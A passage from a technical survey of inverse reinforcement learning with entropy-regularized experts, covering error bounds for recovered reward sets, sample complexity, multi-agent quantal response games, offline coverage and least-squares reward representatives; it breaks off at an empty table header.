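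A soft-optimal expert with a non-uniform policy rules out the zero reward, so the cap must be larger than the size of the smallest reward in the true set. If the two are equal, a slight tilt of the estimated set can leave it with no reward under the cap. One safe choice is r₀ = λ log π̂. If both policies give every action probability at least α, and B = 2λ log(1/α), then the Hausdorff distance is at most 4ε. Capped rewards can have a range of 2B, so the part of ε due to error in the dynamics is at most 2γηB/(1−γ).

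### The least-squares representative

Belomestny and colleagues avoid unbounded sets by reporting a single reward, λ log π̂ with its projection onto the shaping space removed. An error in P̂ changes the shaping space and therefore the projection. They bound the change in the projection using the expert-weighted norm. Averaging a function V of the state over next states gives PV. This averaging can't increase the function's norm, because squaring is convex and the visit shares are stationary, so the norm of V − γPV is at least (1−γ) times the norm of V.

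Now take any shaping term V − γPV of length 1. Its V has length at most 1/(1−γ). The estimated shaping term built from the same V is at most γκ/(1−γ) away, where the operator error κ is the largest length that (P̂−P)f can have when f has length 1. The same argument works from the estimated space back to the true one if P̂ also never increases length. Splitting the difference of the two projections, Π̂ and Π, into one piece for each direction and adding the bounds gives

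‖Π̂ − Π‖ ≤ 2γκ/(1−γ).

Belomestny and colleagues bound the dynamics error in the reported reward using their projector lemma. If two linear maps A and B satisfy ‖Ax‖ ≥ σ_A‖x‖ and ‖Bx‖ ≥ σ_B‖x‖ for every x, the projections onto their ranges differ by at most ‖A−B‖(1/σ_A + 1/σ_B). The dynamics error is then at most 2γκ/(1−γ) times the length of λ log π̂, and they bound that length by λ log(1/α).

Their P̂ approximates the true P on a finite set of basis functions and is constructed so that it never increases length. A transition matrix estimated from counts need not have that property, since the visit shares are stationary under the true P but generally not under P̂. This does not matter if there are finitely many states and the expert visits all of them, because the true and estimated shaping spaces then have the same dimension. The largest distance from a unit vector in one space to the other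 space is therefore the same in both directions, and it equals ‖Π̂−Π‖, the sine of the largest principal angle. So one direction of the argument is enough, and it gives γκ/(1−γ), without the factor 2 and without a condition on P̂.

In the earlier two-state example, κ is 0.05 if the expert visits all four state-action pairs equally often. At γ = 0.9, the sharper bound is then 0.45. The actual sine is 0.25 when the process never changes state, which is within a factor of two of the bound, but only 0.03 when the process jumps at random, so there the bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 4.95, which is uninformative because two projections never differ by more than 1.

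The length of λ log π̂ is often much smaller than λ log(1/α). If π̂ is exact, the squared length of λ log π̂ is λ² times the expert's average of (log π)². Since x(log x)² is at most about 0.54 for x between 0 and 1, the length is at most 0.74λ√|A| at any horizon. With four actions, λ = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.5, while λ log(1/α) is 11.4 at the floor from the previous section. With this bound, the effective horizon enters the dynamics error once, through the projection, instead of twice.

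However, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the operator error κ large. Although the norm gives little weight to reward errors at rarely visited states, it magnifies errors in the probability of reaching them. For example, if a state makes up one visit in 10,000, the function f that equals 100 there and 0 elsewhere has norm 1. If P̂ overstates the probability of entering that state by 0.05 everywhere, κ is at least 5.

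### When the dynamics error does no harm

If a learner reports λ log π̂, the compatible reward with V = 0, errors in the dynamics don't affect the result because that reward doesn't involve P̂. More generally, the term γ(P̂−P)V is zero whenever P̂ predicts the average next V correctly. For example, P̂ can be badly wrong about how probability is split between two next states of equal value without adding error to the reward.

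Any other V is also harmless as long as the agent acts under P̂. The characterization of compatible rewards holds for every transition law, so π̂ is the soft-optimal policy in P̂ for the reward λ log π̂ + V − γP̂V, whatever V is. In the example with G and B, the recovered reward's 0.45 penalty for taking a exactly offsets the better future that P̂ predicts after a, so the simulated agent picks a half the time, just as the expert does. A learner that tests its reward in the same simulator it used to fit that reward will therefore always see a perfect match with π̂, no matter how wrong the simulator is.

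The error appears when the agent acts under the true dynamics, even if nobody has deliberately changed the environment. Up to shaping terms under the true dynamics, the agent then optimizes λ log π̂ + γ(P−P̂)V. In the same example, the recovered reward penalizes action a, and the true dynamics provide no advantage to offset the penalty. At λ = 1, the agent takes a 39% of the time when γ = 0.9 and 0.7% of the time when γ = 0.99, whereas the expert took it half the time. The effect can be larger if such errors recur along a trajectory. Together, the shared-V bound and the previous section's reward-to-policy bound give an upper limit of 2γηR/(λ(1−γ)²) on the change in log-probability, which is 9 for η = 0.05, R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

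It also appears when the learner normalizes the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the reward's average under a reference policy in each state, and show that computing this normalized reward generally requires that policy's Q-function, which depends on P. If a reference action a₀ has zero reward, the learner solves V(s) = γP̂V(s,a₀) − λ log π̂(a₀|s), so the error in P̂ accumulates in V and then enters again through P̂V when the learner computes the reward for other actions. If the policy is known exactly, the error in V is at most 1/(1−γ) times the shared-V error, and the error in the reward is at most 2/(1−γ) times it. For the reward, the 0.45 and 4.95 in the table become worst cases of 9 and 990.

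Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make the error in the recovered reward even larger. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example for an ordinary expert in which arbitrarily close transition laws have feasible reward sets at least 1 apart, with rewards between −1 and 1. A similar problem arises with a soft-optimal expert. Suppose action a leads to state G with probability 0.52, action b leads there with probability 0.50, both otherwise lead to B, and V(G) − V(B) is 10. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so the difference in how often the expert takes them comes entirely from future value, and λ log(π(a)/π(b)) is 0.9 × 0.02 × 10, or 0.18. A learner that estimates the probability of reaching G from a as 0.47 divides 0.18 by 0.9 × (−0.03) and concludes that G is worse than B by 6.7. Its reward still fits the policy perfectly.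 Without sampling error, the restriction would have helped to identify the reward, but here it prevents the learner from attributing the discrepancy to the immediate reward of a.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a stricter result that is consistent with these cases. If every reward the learner might infer must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, only the entropy weight in the soft-optimal model can be wrong, so the dynamics must be correct. This result doesn't apply to the reward λ log π because the learner sets V = 0 in advance rather than choosing freely from the estimated set.

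## Sample complexity of estimating the whole feasible reward set

The two previous sections bound the error in the reward for given errors in the policy and the dynamics. The number of samples needed to make those errors small enough depends on what the learner has to return, and returning the whole feasible set requires the most. For experts that maximize reward without an entropy bonus, the known upper and lower bounds on this number match up to logarithmic factors. The earlier sections imply a similar upper bound for soft-optimal experts, plus the additional samples needed to estimate action probabilities. Most published results that treat entropy directly concern games.

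### The benchmark for fully optimal experts

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has a generative model and estimates the whole feasible reward set. The PAC guarantee requires the Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the true set to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, the process lasts H steps, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

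If the transition probabilities can change from step to step, every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

samples on some problem. Querying every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the probabilities stay the same over time, H² replaces H³ in both results. The main versions of both theorems take the expert's policy as known, so the formula counts samples of the environment and not demonstrations.

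The upper bound follows from the Lipschitz bound for feasible sets in the previous section. With a known policy, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2H times the largest summed error in the next-state probabilities of any state-action pair. After n samples of a pair, that summed error is at most √(2β/n) with high probability, where β is log(SA/δ) plus a term that grows linearly in S, up to a logarithmic factor. Setting 2H√(2β/n) equal to ε gives n = 8H²β/ε² samples per pair. The factor H² appears because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the value of all remaining steps. There are SA pairs to sample. If the dynamics vary over time, each pair needs separate samples for each of the H steps.

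The S inside the parentheses comes from the Hausdorff distance. For one fixed value function V, the learner only has to estimate the average next value PV, and the accuracy of an average doesn't depend on how many next states there are. But the feasible set contains a reward for every V, including a V that is high where the estimate P̂ is too high and low where P̂ is too low. To be accurate for that V too, the learner has to estimate the whole next-state distribution. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues used a weaker criterion that fixes a pair of rewards in advance, and their rate for errors in the optimal Q-values, γ²SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²), has no second factor of S.

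With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, dynamics that stay the same at every step, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculation gives about 11 million samples per state-action pair and 450 million in total. Lowering δ to one in a million raises both numbers by only about 8%, because nearly all of β comes from the term in S.

The proof of the lower bound combines two families of problems in which the expert always plays one known action. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad absorbing state with equal probability, except for one unknown action whose probability of reaching the good state is higher by ε′, which is of order ε/H. To know which rewards make the expert's choice optimal, the learner has to find the unknown action among the A candidates, and this takes on the order of A·log(1/δ)/ε′² samples to do reliably. In the second family, the expert's action leads to all S next states with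 equal probability, and each other action multiplies these probabilities by 1 + ε′ or 1 − ε′ according to a hidden pattern of signs. The number of possible patterns is exponential in S, so identifying one takes on the order of S bits of information. Each sample provides only about ε′² bits, so each action needs on the order of S/ε′² samples. Repeating both constructions in every state gives the two terms of the bound.

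The same paper identifies only one earlier lower bound, by Komanduru and Honorio in 2021, which is on the order of S log S trajectories. It applies to problems with two actions, rewards that depend only on the state, and a margin between the best and second-best action. The bound does not include an accuracy ε because it concerns picking one reward from a finite list.

Other kinds of prior knowledge, besides restricting rewards to depend only on the state, can also make the set harder to estimate. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples. If the learner keeps only rewards that stay the same over time, two arbitrarily close transition laws can have feasible sets at least 1/4 apart. If it keeps only rewards under which the expert's action beats the others by a fixed margin, a small error in the dynamics can leave the estimated set empty when the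 horizon is long. The paper presents these cases as a limit on estimating the set through P̂, not as proof that such rewards are impossible to learn.

### Estimating action probabilities

For an ordinary expert, the learner only needs to know which actions the expert plays in each state. Suppose the expert plays each of its optimal actions at least a tenth of the time. With 10 states and 4 actions, 64 visits to each state are enough to see every optimal action with 95% confidence, whatever the value of ε. If the expert is soft-optimal, the learner needs the logarithm of each action's probability. Estimating the logarithm of a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 900 visits to the state, and halving the error quadruples that number.

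Entropy regularization makes the reward easier to identify, since the feasible set shrinks to one class of rewards that differ by potential shaping. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the regularized problem "in some sense easier", because each reward then has a unique optimal policy. However, estimating the feasible set requires more demonstrations, because every feasible reward depends on the exact action probabilities.

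The bound for capped sets in the previous section turns into a sample count. Let every action have probability at least α, and cap rewards at 2λ log(2/α) in absolute value, which leaves room for sampling error to halve the smallest probability. Standard concentration inequalities for the policy and the dynamics then give a set within ε of the true one, for small ε, if the learner has about

λ² log(SA/δ)/(αε²) expert actions in each state, and

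γ²λ² log²(2/α)(log(SA/δ) + S)/((1−γ)²ε²) transitions from each state-action pair,

up to constants and logarithms of the sample size. The second line has the same form as the benchmark for unchanging dynamics, with the effective horizon in place of H and an extra factor for the size of the cap. The first line has no counterpart there. In the earlier table of probability floors, 1/α is about 88,000 at λ = 1. A generative model lets the learner choose the state but not the expert's action, so it does nothing to make rare actions more frequent. A later section on lower bounds examines whether any estimator can avoid this cost.

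If P is known, the only error comes from estimating the policy. The true and estimated sets are then parallel, so their Hausdorff distance is at most λ‖log π̂ − log π‖ even without a cap on the rewards. The learner can also return a slightly thicker set that is likely to contain the true one. Suppose b bounds the error of every estimated log-probability, and let the set contain all r for which some V satisfies |r − V + γPV − λ log π̂| ≤ λb at every state and action. This set contains every feasible reward, and each reward in it lies within 2λb of the feasible reward with the same V.

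*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses similar robust sets for a single soft-optimal agent whose reward changes over time. The paper writes the feasible set as a system of linear equations in r and V and searches that set for the reward with the fewest changes. For a known policy, a greedy algorithm finds that reward exactly, in polynomial time. It works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward fits before starting the next.

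The algorithm needs the tolerance when the policy is only an estimate. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a reward that stays constant over time has to satisfy 400 equations with 140 unknowns, 40 for the reward and 100 for the values. These equations have a solution under the true policy, but sampling noise almost always makes them inconsistent. Without a tolerance, the algorithm would then report changes in a reward that never changed.

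Few results of this kind exist for a single agent. Belomestny and colleagues observe that identifiability work mostly characterizes the whole feasible set, while their own finite-sample guarantees are for the least-squares representative.

### Entropy-regularized games

In a game, each player's best action depends on what the others do. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study two players with opposed interests. One player maximizes the expected payoff plus λ times the entropy of its own choices, and the other minimizes the payoff while also valuing entropy. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the softmax of its expected payoffs against the other. If μ and ν are the two strategies and Q(a,b) is the payoff to the first player, then

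Σ_b ν(b)[Q(a,b) − Q(1,b)] = λ log(μ(a)/μ(1))

for every action a of the first player, and a matching equation holds for the second.

These equations constrain payoffs only on average over the opponent's play. In a game with five actions per player, there are 25 payoffs and 8 equations, so at least 17 degrees of freedom remain. For a single agent, the corresponding ambiguity is one number per state. Liao and colleagues reduce the ambiguity in games by assuming that payoffs are weighted sums of d known features with unknown weights θ. The equations then take the form Xθ = y, where X depends on the strategies and y contains the scaled log-ratios. The equilibrium determines θ if and only if X has rank d. In that case, the learner estimates both strategies and solves the equations by least squares.

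If the rank is lower, the learner should return a set. It can't just solve the estimated equations, because a small error may change their rank. Suppose that two of the true equations coincide and both require θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, so that the feasible set is a line. Sampling error might turn the second into θ₁ + 1.02θ₂ = 1.01, which makes θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.5 the only solution. If the coefficient were 1.03 instead of 1.02, the solution would be θ₁ ≈ 0.67 and θ₂ ≈ 0.33. With the coefficient at 1.02, a learner that accepts a total residual of up to 0.05 keeps the part of the line from θ₂ = −2 to θ₂ = 3.

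Liao and colleagues construct confidence sets meant to contain all feasible parameters. A short calculation shows why such sets can converge. Let X̂ and ŷ be estimates of X and y in the true equations Xθ = y, and let the set contain every θ of bounded length for which ‖X̂θ − ŷ‖ is at most a tolerance t. If t exceeds the residual that sampling error can cause at a true solution, the set contains every true solution within the length limit. Each θ in the set also satisfies the true equations to within 2t, so it lies within 2t/σ of an exact solution, where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of X. If the strategies are estimated from the frequencies of N observed plays and have a probability floor, t and this distance can both shrink like 1/√N. Requiring the exact solution to meet the length limit multiplies the distance bound by a constant, provided some true solution lies strictly inside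 the limit. For games with several states, Liao and colleagues also estimate the transitions. Their framework accepts other estimators of the strategies, such as maximum likelihood.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) drop the assumption that the learner knows λ. The equations become Xθ = λy, where y is now the vector of unscaled log-ratios. As with a single agent, behavior alone can't separate the scale of θ from λ, so they fix the length of θ at a known value C. If X has full rank and play isn't uniform, this determines both θ and λ.

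For the lower-rank case, they define the confidence set as all pairs (θ, λ) with ‖θ‖ = C and ‖X̂θ − λŷ‖² ≤ κ. They assume a lower bound on the probabilities and a known upper bound λ_max on the true temperature. The confidence set then contains the whole identified set with probability at least 1 − δ if κ is at least (c₁C + c₂λ_max)² times the squared error of the estimated strategies. This squared error is of order (m+n)log(1/δ)/N for players with m and n actions, and the constants c₁ and c₂ bound how strongly errors in the strategies affect X̂ and ŷ.

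This guarantee covers only one of the two directions in the Hausdorff distance. A set containing every possible pair would also satisfy it, so bounding the distance requires a separate argument that the estimated set isn't much too large.

The coverage argument multiplies the error in ŷ by each pair's temperature, so it works for pairs with λ ≤ λ_max. Limiting only the true temperature doesn't ensure that all compatible pairs satisfy this. Let θ₀ be the shortest solution of Xθ = y. If the rank of X is too low, the learner can add to λθ₀ any vector that X maps to zero, scaled so that the total length is C. Every temperature from just above zero up to C/‖θ₀‖ therefore fits the same play. Setting λ_max above C/‖θ₀‖ would include all these temperatures, and the learner may be able to estimate C/‖θ₀‖ from the data.

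Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow any number of players whose interests need not be opposed. Their criterion replaces the distance between rewards with the Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by changing its strategy alone. Each reward in one set must have a counterpart in the other such that the recovered strategies have a gap of at most ε in the true game. For players without an entropy bonus, uniform sampling with a generative model satisfies the criterion with on the order of

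γ²R²_max S·ΠᵢAᵢ/((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples, up to logarithms, where Aᵢ is the number of actions of player i and rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The product counts joint actions. Ten players with four actions each have about a million of them, and the learner has to sample each one in every state.

One observed Nash equilibrium gives little information about the payoffs of actions nobody takes, so many different games fit it. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) address this in the NeurIPS version by adding entropy regularization, which they say gives a unique equilibrium. They then analyze how estimation errors affect the learned policy's performance, which again differs from measuring the distance between reward sets.

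When players' interests are not opposed, the quantal response equilibrium is generally unique only if the temperature λ is high enough. Suppose two players each earn 2 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. This game has three quantal response equilibria when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, each player chooses the first action with probability 0.979 in one equilibrium, 0.5 in another and 0.021 in the third.

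Multiple equilibria don't invalidate the inverse equations, which use the strategies the players actually follow. A more serious problem is that very different games can share an equilibrium. If both players choose the first action 97.9% of the time at λ = 0.5, its expected payoff must be about 1.92 higher than the other action's. This is true in the coordination game, but also in a game where the first action pays 1.92 more whatever the other player does. If the other player switched actions, a player would still favor the first action in the second game, but not in the coordination game. Entropy regularization replaces one inequality per player with one equation, which is not enough to tell these games apart.

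### States and actions missing from a fixed data set

Without a generative model, the learner cannot choose which states appear in its data. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so it can visit every reachable state, but a state that can be reached only through five consecutive actions of probability 0.01 each appears on average once in 10 billion attempts.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) bounds the chance that a data set misses some state the expert can visit. If there are K such states and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, then N independent trajectories miss at least one with probability at most K(1−p)ᴺ. So log(K/δ)/p trajectories are enough to see them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For K = 100, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 760 trajectories.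 Some states may still appear only once, which is far too few visits to estimate a log-probability.

At a state the expert never visits, any set of immediate rewards fits some policy. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, full knowledge of the policy leaves 10 free numbers. Each visited state supplies 3 equations, so if the expert never visits 2 of the states, the other 8 supply 24 equations for 40 rewards, which leaves 16 free numbers. More visits to those 8 states don't reduce this number.

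An action missing from a visited state is a different case, because its absence is informative. As in the earlier two-action example, m visits without it put its probability below about 3/m with 95% confidence, which limits its reward from above. If the data also contain no transitions for that action, the limit depends on where it might lead. For a given V, every reward below

λ log(3/m) + V(s) − γ max V

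is compatible with the missing observations wherever the action leads, while a reward above λ log(3/m) + V(s) − γ min V is too high under any dynamics. Take m = 100, λ = 1, γ = 0.9, V(s) = 5 and values between 0 and 10. Rewards below −7.5 are safe and rewards above 1.5 are excluded. Between the two, the answer depends on transitions the learner hasn't seen.

Work on ordinary experts uses the same distinction to define what an offline learner can aim to estimate. According to *Reward Compatibility*, one line of work estimates the tightest subset and superset of the feasible set that the data allow. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli introduced these targets in *Offline Inverse RL*. The subset presumably contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition law consistent with the data, and the superset those feasible under at least one.

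For a soft-optimal expert, the subset can be very small. Suppose the learner knows the policy everywhere and the dynamics of at least one action in each state, but knows nothing about the transitions of one other action. For any proposed reward, the actions with known dynamics determine V. The reward of the other action can then fit every possible transition law only if V is the same in all states, so the subset consists of λ log π plus a constant. The subset is larger for an ordinary expert that never takes the action, because a sufficiently low reward explains that choice under any dynamics.

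For ordinary experts, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) instead estimate a reward mapping, a function that turns a choice of V and action penalties into a reward. Its possible outputs make up the feasible set. Comparing the true and estimated mappings at the same inputs amounts to measuring the shared-V error of the previous section. Their method is penalty-based under the classification in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026). It lowers the estimated reward where data are scarce, so that an agent trained on that reward has less reason to go there.

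Coverage conditions in offline learning typically limit how much rarer a state-action pair can be in the data than under the policy of interest. Suppose each pair's frequency under that policy is at most C times its frequency in the data. For a fixed V with range v, the shared-V error from the dynamics, averaged over the pairs the policy visits, is then at most of order γv√(C·SA/N) after N observed transitions. The data need not cover pairs the policy never visits, but accuracy on those pairs is not guaranteed, whereas the Hausdorff distance in the benchmark counts an error in any state in full.

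### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

The benchmark sample complexity grows with S²A because there are SA next-state distributions, and each takes on the order of S samples to learn. For a million states and four actions, S²A is 4 trillion, before multiplying by H²/ε². The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Reducing the number of samples requires known structure in the environment or a less demanding target.

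*Reward Compatibility* measures how compatible each reward is with the demonstrations, whereas a feasible set only separates rewards that fit from rewards that don't. For ordinary experts, compatibility depends on how much return the expert gives up if that reward is the true one. The associated algorithm, CATY-IRL, classifies a candidate reward as compatible if the estimated loss is below a threshold, without having to construct the whole feasible set.

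The same idea has a convenient form for soft-optimal experts. Let V_r and π_r be the soft value function and the soft-optimal policy for a candidate reward r. Substituting r = λ log π_r + V_r − γPV_r into the expert's total reward and entropy bonus makes the V terms cancel along the trajectory, except for the first. The expert's loss from a starting state s₀ is therefore

λ E Σₜ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_r(·|sₜ)),

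where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average runs over the expert's trajectories. The loss is zero exactly when π_r agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits.

Computing the loss itself requires the expert's entropy, but comparing two candidates does not, because the entropy is the same in both losses and cancels. If P is known and the learner can solve the forward problem for V_r, it only needs to estimate the difference between the two candidates' average returns along the demonstrations. For rewards between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most ε after

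2R² log(2/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²)

long trajectories. With R = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 trajectories for any number of states. Comparing a million candidates with one baseline at the same overall confidence takes about 14,000.

The computation can still be hard in a large environment, and if P is unknown, the learner also needs samples to estimate V_r. Like the expert-weighted norm, the loss gives little weight to errors in states the expert rarely visits.

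### Demonstrators who share no soft-optimal explanation

Kim and colleagues study feasible sets for several imperfect demonstrators, assuming that the learner knows an upper limit on how suboptimal each one is. Their set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, so adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge it. They prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior and the mixture's average limit is small, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward in the set. A maximum-entropy estimator can fail badly on such data. The one they analyze assumes that all demonstrators share one reward and differ only in temperature, and it sets each temperature from that demonstrator's limit before fitting the reward.

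Their counterexample has one state and two actions, and the first action is truly better. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to one, so the gap (the first action's reward minus the second's) lies between −1 and 1. One good demonstrator takes the first action with probability 1 − q and has a declared limit of q. Several bad demonstrators always take the second action and have a declared limit of 1, which allows any behavior. For any chosen temperatures, enough bad demonstrators make the estimated gap strongly negative. Kim and colleagues' own set excludes every gap below −q/(1−q), because the good demonstrator would exceed its limit at such a gap.

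For q = 0.1 and inverse temperatures 1/λ of 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, their condition guarantees a gap of −0.5 or lower with 27 bad demonstrators. The estimate turns negative with more than 8. Maximizing the likelihood under other assumptions about the temperatures gives these results for the same 27:

| Inverse temperatures | Estimated reward gap |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 (good) and 1 (bad) | −0.69 |
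| Fixed at 10 (good) and 0.01 (bad) | 0.21 |
| Fixed at 10 (good) and 1/27 (bad) | 0.17 |
| Fitted for each group, between 0 and 10 | −1 |
| Fitted for each group, between −10 and 10 | −1 and 1 fit equally well |

The proof depends on setting the temperatures before the number of bad demonstrators. The estimated gap is positive as long as the inverse temperatures of the bad demonstrators add up to less than (1 − 2q) times that of the good one, which is 8 here. The construction therefore fails against a learner that divides a fixed total inverse temperature among the bad demonstrators, as in the third row, however many there are.

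Fitting the temperatures to the data makes the result worse. The likelihood is highest when the model treats the bad demonstrators as almost perfectly rational and the good one as choosing at random, and a single bad demonstrator is enough to cause this. Fitting also discards the declared limits, the only evidence about which demonstrator to trust. If inverse temperatures can be negative, so that some demonstrators prefer worse actions, the data are symmetric and can't determine the sign of the gap.

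The failure can thus occur even when the temperatures aren't fixed in advance, although a suitable fixed choice can prevent it. It occurs because the shared-reward model is false for these data. A soft-optimal agent takes the better of two actions more than half the time at any positive temperature, so the bad demonstrators cannot be soft-optimal for the true reward. The demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' grid-world experiment depart from the model too. Each knows one of 20 portals and behaves as if the others didn't exist. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy estimator, which used an inverse temperature of 1 for every demonstrator.

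The bounds for a single soft-optimal expert with a known temperature are unaffected, since they assume that the model is true. A learner with several demonstrators can partly check that assumption before fitting anything. In a one-state, two-action problem with a shared reward, the log-ratio of the action probabilities equals the reward gap divided by the demonstrator's temperature, so it must have the same sign for every demonstrator. The demonstrators in the counterexample fail this check because their log-ratios have opposite signs.

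## Finite-sample bounds for recovering one chosen reward from the feasible set

A learner that reports a single reward needs only one value function V, which removes the extra factor of S from the sample complexity of estimating the whole feasible set. The learner usually estimates the expert's policy first, then turns λ log π̂ into the chosen reward by finding the V that the normalization requires.

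The first stage is ordinary classification, with the state as the input and the action as the label. The learner picks the policy under which the observed actions are most likely. Imitation learning researchers call this behavior cloning, and economists call the resulting estimates conditional choice probabilities. Kang traces the use of these estimates to Hotz and Miller in 1993.

### Two kinds of representative

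The least-squares reward of Belomestny and colleagues is the compatible reward with the smallest expert-weighted norm. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero shows that, for every state s, the expert's average reward on visits to s must equal γ times the average reward it earned one step earlier, on the way into s. Averaging this over all states makes the expert's long-run average reward equal to γ times itself, so that average must be zero. A true reward that is positive everywhere therefore cannot be the least-squares reward.

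The other kind of normalization uses a reference policy ν and a function g of the state, and requires

Σₐ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state.

If ν always picks one action a₀, this fixes the reward of a₀, which researchers call an anchor action. If ν is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. Inserting r = λ log π + V − γPV gives

V(s) = Σₐ ν(a|s) [ g(s) − λ log π(a|s) + γPV(s,a) ].

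So V is the ordinary discounted value of following ν when the reward is g − λ log π. The equation for V is linear and has exactly one bounded solution.

In the earlier example with one state, two actions, a reward gap of 1 and λ = 1, making the second action an anchor with reward zero gives the rewards (1, 0). Making the rewards sum to zero gives (0.5, −0.5), and the least-squares rule gives (0.27, −0.73). All three produce the same behavior.

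*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which introduces these general normalizations, also describes a case where g comes from data. Suppose one medical database records patients' states and treatments, and another, collected under the same treatment policy, records states and outcomes but not treatments. The average outcome in each state then estimates g(s) for ν = π. If the outcome measures the reward, the true reward satisfies this normalization, so the chosen representative is the true reward. An anchor action recovers the true reward only if the learner knows the expert's reward for that action.

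### The least-squares reward when the dynamics are known

Belomestny and colleagues first analyze an ideal second stage, in which the learner knows P and the expert's long-run visit shares exactly. The projection then can't amplify the policy error, so they only need to determine how quickly that error falls with the number of demonstrations.

The mixing time τ_mix measures how long correlation lasts in the expert's run of N state-action pairs. From any starting point, the chain's distribution is within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution after τ_mix steps, within 1/16 after 2τ_mix steps, and so on.

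Let F be the class of policies, all with probability floor α, over which the learner maximizes the likelihood. The size of F enters through its covering number, the number of policies needed so that every member of F lies within ε of one of them at every state and action. The theorem assumes that the logarithm of this number is at most D log(Λ/ε), as is typical for a model with D free parameters. Writing L for log(1/α) + 2, Theorem 4.5 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to an absolute constant,

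‖R̂ − R*‖²_ρ ≲ λ²L · { Δ(F) + (L·τ_mix/N) · [ D log((1 + ΛN/τ_mix)/α) + log(√(2χ)/δ) ] }.

Here Δ(F) is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert that any policy in F achieves, plus any penalty the learner puts on that policy. It is zero if F contains the expert and there is no penalty. The number χ is 1 if the run starts from the long-run distribution and larger otherwise.

The squared error falls like 1/N, up to logarithms, because the variance in the proof shrinks along with the error. Suppose F contains the expert's policy π. Because π̂ has the highest likelihood, the sample average of log(π/π̂) is at most zero, while its true average is the divergence K(π̂). So K(π̂) is at most the gap between the two averages. A Bernstein inequality for Markov chains bounds that gap by roughly √(τ_mix·V/N), where V is the variance of the log-ratio. V is at most a multiple of L·K(π̂),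 since two similar policies have log-ratios close to zero. This gives K ≤ √(cK) with c of order 1/N, so K is at most of order c. If V did not shrink with K, the same argument would give only √c, which is of order 1/√N. The covering number appears because π̂ depends on the data, so the inequality has to hold for all policies in F at once.

The effective horizon doesn't appear directly in the formula, but it can enter through α, because log(1/α) is linear in the horizon when α is the floor from bounded rewards. The formula contains log(1/α) three times, so the bound on the squared error can grow like the cube of the horizon.

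A rough calculation shows how conservative the bound is. Take 10 states, 4 actions, λ = 10 and a floor of 0.092, as in the earlier table for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. Let F contain all policies above the floor, so that D = 30 and Λ is about 1, and let τ_mix = 5, N = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and χ = 1. Without its absolute constant, the bound on the squared error is about 0.36λ². A direct large-sample calculation for a table of action frequencies gives a squared error of at most S(|A|−1)λ²/N, or 0.0003λ². At λ = 10, taking square roots gives errors of about 6 and 0.17, for a reward whose range is 1.

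Part of the difference comes from τ_mix. Given the current state, each action is drawn from π(·|s) independently of the past. Correlation between neighboring states therefore affects a table of action frequencies only by changing how evenly visits are spread over the states, and this effect fades as N grows. The Bernstein inequality applies to any function of the chain and does not use this independence.

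### Smooth Q-functions and the dimension of the state

With continuous states there are infinitely many action probabilities to learn, so the analysis needs a smoothness assumption. Theorem 4.8 takes states in the d-dimensional unit cube and assumes that each action's Q-function has smoothness β and size at most K in the corresponding Hölder norm. For β = 1 this bounds how fast Q can change, and for β = 2 it also bounds how fast the gradient of Q can change. The theorem also assumes that Q-values in the same state differ by at most a known Γ.

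Approximating such a function to within Kε takes a neural network with about ε^(−d/β) nonzero weights. A smaller ε reduces the misfit Δ(F), which is of order K²ε²/λ², but the extra weights raise the estimation error, which is of order |A|τ_mix·ε^(−d/β)/N. Balancing the two gives a squared reward error of order

K^(2d/(2β+d)) · (λ²|A|τ_mix/N)^(2β/(2β+d)),

up to powers of log N and a smaller term that depends on δ. A lower bound in a later section has the same exponents. With λ = K = 1 and |A|τ_mix = 100, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the rate works out as follows:

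| State dimension d | Smoothness β | Error after N pairs | Pairs for an error of 0.1 | Extra data to halve the error |
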